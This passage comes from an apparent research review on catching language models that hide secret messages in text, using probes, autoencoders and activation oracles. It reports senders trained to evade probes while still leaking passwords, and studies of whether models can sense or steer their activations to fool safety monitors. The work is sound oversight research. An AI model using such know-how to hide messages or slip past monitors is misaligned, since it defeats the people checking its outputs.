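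The question itself can cause errors. Asking an oracle whether a letter hides a password suggests a plausible answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles confidently invented explanations. Rewording a question also shifted the oracles' scores by up to about 10%. An auditor should therefore ask the same question about honest letters and see how often the oracle answers yes. A "no" isn't conclusive either, because fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports from tests on Taboo models.

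### Cost and checking

| Method | Needed beforehand | Cost | How to check a reading | Closest result for hidden messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | One weighted sum per reading | Test on held-out labelled cases | Recovered passwords from trained senders |
| J-lens | A thousand ordinary texts | One matrix multiplication per layer | Swap two words and watch the behaviour | Revealed a card count that a receiver had decoded |
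| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations | Expensive training and naming, then cheap readings | Examine a feature's examples, or change its strength | Traced which of two sums produced an answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | A large set of activations | Expensive training, then about 500 tokens of text per activation | Check claims against the text, or edit the description | Described a false statement as a trick on a grader |
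| Activation oracle | General training data and a question | Fine-tuning, then one written answer per question | Ask about secrets that the auditor already knows | Revealed a word that a model was trained not to say |

Natural language autoencoders are too slow for monitoring every letter. Describing every token of a 300-token letter would require generating about 150,000 tokens. The main stage of training an autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A bank might be able to skip this training if the contractor had started from a public model, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for some public models. They report that an autoencoder seems to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully.

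The J-lens takes little enough compute to run on every letter, but someone would have to decide which words should raise an alarm. It would then be a detector like any other and would need a false-positive rate measured on innocent letters. Choosing the words after looking at a few guilty examples would also bring back the problem of testing on familiar codes.

The more open-ended methods are better suited to finding out what to test for. In the audit of the model with the hidden objective, The Decoder reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the underlying cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while agents limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. That rate is far too low to clear a suspicious model, but one correct guess could show an investigator what to look for, and a probe could then test it on thousands of letters.

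## Could a capable model keep its encoding out of a probe's sight?

A probe can flag none of thousands of letters even though some of them contain hidden passwords. This can happen without a scheming model, meaning one that pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate.

### Why a probe might miss a message

A model may encode messages automatically, without any intent to do so. An intent probe would then find nothing, though a payload probe, which looks for the hidden message itself, might still work.

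A probe may also miss encoding that differs from its training data, for instance because the model uses an unfamiliar code. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming and does nothing to disguise its activations.

Training may also have hidden the signal from the probe. A contractor could do this deliberately, or a developer could do it by accident by penalising the model whenever a probe flags it. The model doesn't need to want to escape detection in either case. A scheming model might evade the probe without further training, but only if it could change what the probe measures without corrupting the message.

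An auditor who can decode the messages can often tell which explanation is right. If adding examples of the new code to the training data restores detection, the old data were too narrow. If a payload probe recovers the password but a well-tested intent probe finds nothing, the model is probably encoding by reflex. If even a new payload probe trained on this model's own activations can't recover secrets that the model is demonstrably sending, that kind of probe can't read the signal.

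### Five senders and two probes

In the follow-up study, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues tested how robust payload probes are. They built senders from five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Phi-4 14B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each secret was four printable characters, which could include digits and punctuation, so there were more than 175 times as many possible secrets as in the January study. On average, the senders transmitted 48.6% of secrets without error.

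Both probes predicted the secret from the activations. One was the January study's ridge regression, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can also learn nonlinear patterns. For each layer, the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the base model's scores, which gives a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. They flagged a model only if its score exceeded the threshold at every layer they checked.

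Each probe missed a different one of the five senders, so together they flagged all five. Using both probes could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 10%, because an innocent model has two chances to be flagged, but requiring every layer to exceed its threshold should lower that rate.

The researchers trained models further to avoid such probes. These models evaded both probes, including the neural network, which was not used in that training, and still transmitted 58% to 79% of secrets exactly.

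Westphal, Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough detector with access to all the activations could in principle still recover the secret. Using a larger neural network as the detector restored detection only for Phi-4, and only when the network was very large. Changing the test prompts worked much better.

### Why hidden content needs spare variation

Suppose a sender has one bit to hide, and a probe can read one activation, which is either positive or negative. If positive always meant 1, the probe would quickly learn to read the bit. Now suppose positive means 1 when the user writes "Please help me" and 0 when the user writes "Can you help me". If both phrasings are equally common, a positive activation means 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the activation alone gives no information about the bit, and neither does the phrasing alone. The bit can be determined only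 from the two together, which information theorists call synergy.

A linear probe can't detect this combination even if it has access to both parts, because no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. A neural network could learn a single combination like this, but it might need far more examples if the secret depended on many such combinations.

The auditor can remove the ambiguity by starting every prompt with "Can you help me". Positive then always means 0, so even a linear probe can read the bit, although the sender's behavior hasn't changed.

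Westphal, Douglas and colleagues extend this idea to whole secrets. They split a sender's activations into a part that follows the content of the exchange and a part that follows incidental wording in the prompt. Suppose the content part looks just like the base model's for every secret, yet a receiver can recover the secret from the text. Their first theorem shows that the secret must then be hidden in combinations of the two parts.

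Their second theorem limits how much such combinations can hide:

information in the content part ≥ H − V − δ

Here H is the number of bits in the secret, V is the number of bits of variation left in the wording part once the content part is known, and δ is the maximum number of bits the receiver can fail to recover. A sender can't hide more than V bits in the wording. For a secret of four random printable characters, H is about 26, although the code uses 32 bits to store them. If V is 15 and δ is 1, the content part must contain at least 10 bits of information about the secret. If V is 30, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the content part contains any.

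### Testing with one template

To reduce the spare variation, the researchers wrote prompts from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" This might produce "Can you help me plan my holiday?" or "Can you help me repair my bicycle?", which differ in topic but have almost the same phrasing.

The researchers assembled batches of 2,000 prompts, each with a random secret, and raised the number that came from a single template from 250 to 2,000. The rest were varied prompts. They ran separate trials with three different templates. For each batch, they trained new probes on the sender's activations and on the base model's. As the template's share grew, the secret became easier to recover from the senders, and both kinds of probe eventually detected all five models that had passed before.

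The senders still transmitted 52% to 77% of secrets exactly during this test, only slightly less than on the varied prompts, so the probes were detecting a working channel.

When the researchers changed only the secret and kept the rest of the prompt fixed, even the base model's activations revealed a lot about the secret. An auditor therefore can't rely on fixed prompts alone and must also compare the model with its base model. The threshold must come from the base model's scores on the same template, because a threshold set on varied prompts could flag a model that isn't encoding secrets.

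That result also shows a weakness in the theory, which assumes that the secret's effect on the base model's activations is too small to detect. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. It is a reasonable approximation when prompts vary widely but fails when only the secret changes.

The theorem guarantees that the content part contains some information about the secret, but that information could be in a form that neither probe can read. The evidence that these probes can read it comes from the experiment. The researchers didn't measure V, so we don't know whether the template brought it below the theorem's limit. The theory also assumes that the activations determine the output exactly, but models often choose words partly at random.

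The template may work for a simpler reason. The probes' compression keeps the directions that vary most, so using a single template could leave more room for directions that reflect the secret, even if the sender had never hidden it in combinations with the wording. Running the ordinary senders on the same template could test this. If their scores rose as much as the other senders' scores, the template would mostly be reducing noise.

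The explanation matters because the researchers didn't try senders that had adapted to the template test. If the theorem describes what happened, an adapted sender would still have to leave some information in the content part, though perhaps not in a readable form. If the template only reduced noise, there is less reason to expect the test to keep working. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues say they haven't shown that either the evasion or the recovery works outside this scenario, in which a model leaks a short password from its prompt.

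A bank using this test should write several templates that resemble its own letters and keep them secret from the contractor. The researchers checked that the model was still encoding in response to each template, but the bank can't do this without the key.

### Can models sense their own activations?

The senders in these experiments evaded the probes because people had trained them to. A scheming model would have to evade them on its own, which would be easier if it could detect what its activations contained.

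In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text.

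In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar ability in two large open-weight models, but it seems to be crude. They injected 821 concepts into the models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple." They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

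Some of these reports may not reflect sensing. In one setting where Qwen seemed to detect injections well, an injection also led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real, because reports of injected thoughts were more common than such false claims. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a less favourable result, in which models failed to distinguish an injected concept from a prompt designed to make them talk about a certain word.

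However, models may be able to detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections. After researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

None of this shows that a model could detect its own plan to encode a message. The injections were artificial disturbances, whereas a plan would be part of the model's normal processing. To evade a particular probe, the model would also need information about which pattern the probe responds to, and detecting that something is unusual wouldn't provide it.

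### Can models control them?

Lindsey also tested control by asking models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. But most models still represented it above baseline when told not to think about it.

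This may not require the model to monitor itself. Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about a word could mark the word as worth attending to, much as an instruction to write about it would.

Researchers disagree about how completely a model can suppress a concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the model was told to suppress was harder to recover than one that was only mentioned, but much easier than one that was absent. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues describe a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues, in which models told not to think about a concept made it about as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it. Probes missed the concept in most trials.

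Suppressing an unrelated word is easier than hiding an encoding, though. A model copying a sentence doesn't need to represent aquariums, so it can stop representing them without affecting the copy. A sender needs its payload to choose the right words, so it can't suppress the payload completely and still encode it. It might be able to suppress a representation of the bank or of its intent to avoid detection, since it may not need either once it has started encoding. An intent probe could therefore be more vulnerable than a payload probe, but no one seems to have tested this.

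A harder test is whether models can learn to control a score computed from their activations. In similar experiments, people can learn to change their brain activity when given feedback on it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues gave models example sentences with labels computed from their activations, then asked for a new sentence that matched a given label. The models could shift some of their activations toward that label.

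Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could shift its activations without having any access to them. If the examples with one label all describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and its activations will change because the text has changed. They therefore told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. The score rewarded positive sentiment in one condition, rewarded the opposite in another, and was random in the third. In the main sentiment test, the probe's output drifted in the same direction in all three conditions. Some other settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

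The probes in that study were only 73.1% accurate on average, so they could have missed some control. Baldelli and colleagues tested more broadly, with 42 scores and ten open-weight models. They also tested whether control depended on access to the model's own activations by having a different model write the sentences. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but other models of similar skill moved Gemma's scores by about as much. Skill at finding sentences that change the scores could therefore explain the result.

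When the sentence was fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control over their scores. The other three shifted their scores in the requested direction, but their scores when trying to raise them were at most two points higher than when trying to lower them.

Baldelli and colleagues then ran the same kind of test with safety monitors. Eight models repeated sentences that a monitor would flag, such as deceptive answers, and tried to change the monitor's score. None learned to lower it. Qwen3.5-27B raised it slightly, but only when the researchers hadn't told it how the score was calculated. Letting the models reason in writing first didn't help.

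These results are reassuring about models of up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size in either feedback study, but they are weaker evidence about the most capable models. The most capable models Lindsey tested were also the best at noticing injected concepts, although the less capable ones typically showed a larger difference between thinking and not thinking about a word. None of the experiments tested whether a model could encode a message while keeping a probe's score low, and a model that could do either task alone might still fail to do both at once.

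### Keeping the monitor out of training

So far, training has been a much greater threat to probes than models' own efforts to evade them. In tests by Baldelli and colleagues, no model learned to lower a monitor's score without further training. In the study by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, training enabled all five senders to get past two probes. This is a strong reason for developers not to use a monitor as a training signal.

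Suppose a model hides messages in 1,000 of a million letters, and a probe flags 900 of them. The developer penalises the model for every flagged letter, and after training the probe flags only nine. The model may have almost stopped encoding, leaving ten messages, of which the probe misses one. Or it may still hide 1,000 messages, but in a way that makes the probe miss 991. Both changes avoid the penalty equally well, so the developer can't tell from the number of alarms whether the model is now safe or dangerous. This can happen even if nobody intended to create an evasive model.

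Milder uses of a monitor carry the same risk, with less pressure towards evasion. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, ten of which secretly encode messages, and a probe catches nine of those ten. Discarding the nine leaves one encoding model among 91. That is an improvement, but the probe can't detect the one that remains, so running the probe again would add nothing. If the developer kept training new batches and adjusting the method until the probe flagged no models, the pressure towards evasion would grow.

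Developers who keep monitors out of training give up an easy way to correct bad behaviour, which is to penalise the model when a probe detects it. When a probe finds hidden messages, they can still block the letters, withdraw the model, or look for the training data or reward that caused the problem and train again, but these are all slower or more expensive than adding a penalty. The penalty might also have worked, so avoiding it could leave a harmful habit in place for longer. Some researchers are exploring training with detectors for this reason. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues studied lie detectors as a way to oversee preference learning, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers.

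One compromise is to train with one detector and keep another aside to check the result. A second, similar probe isn't enough, because the neural network probe played no part in the senders' further training and still missed all five senders. The detector kept aside should use different evidence, such as the steganographic gap. Developers would also have to avoid retraining the model whenever that detector raised an alarm, or the detector would gradually become part of the training too. If a detector is the last check before release, keeping it out of training altogether seems worth the cost.

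The bank can't enforce this rule on its contractor, and keeping its own probe secret may not help much if training against one probe also defeats others. The bank would be safer if it obtained the training data, inspected it, and fine-tuned a public model itself.
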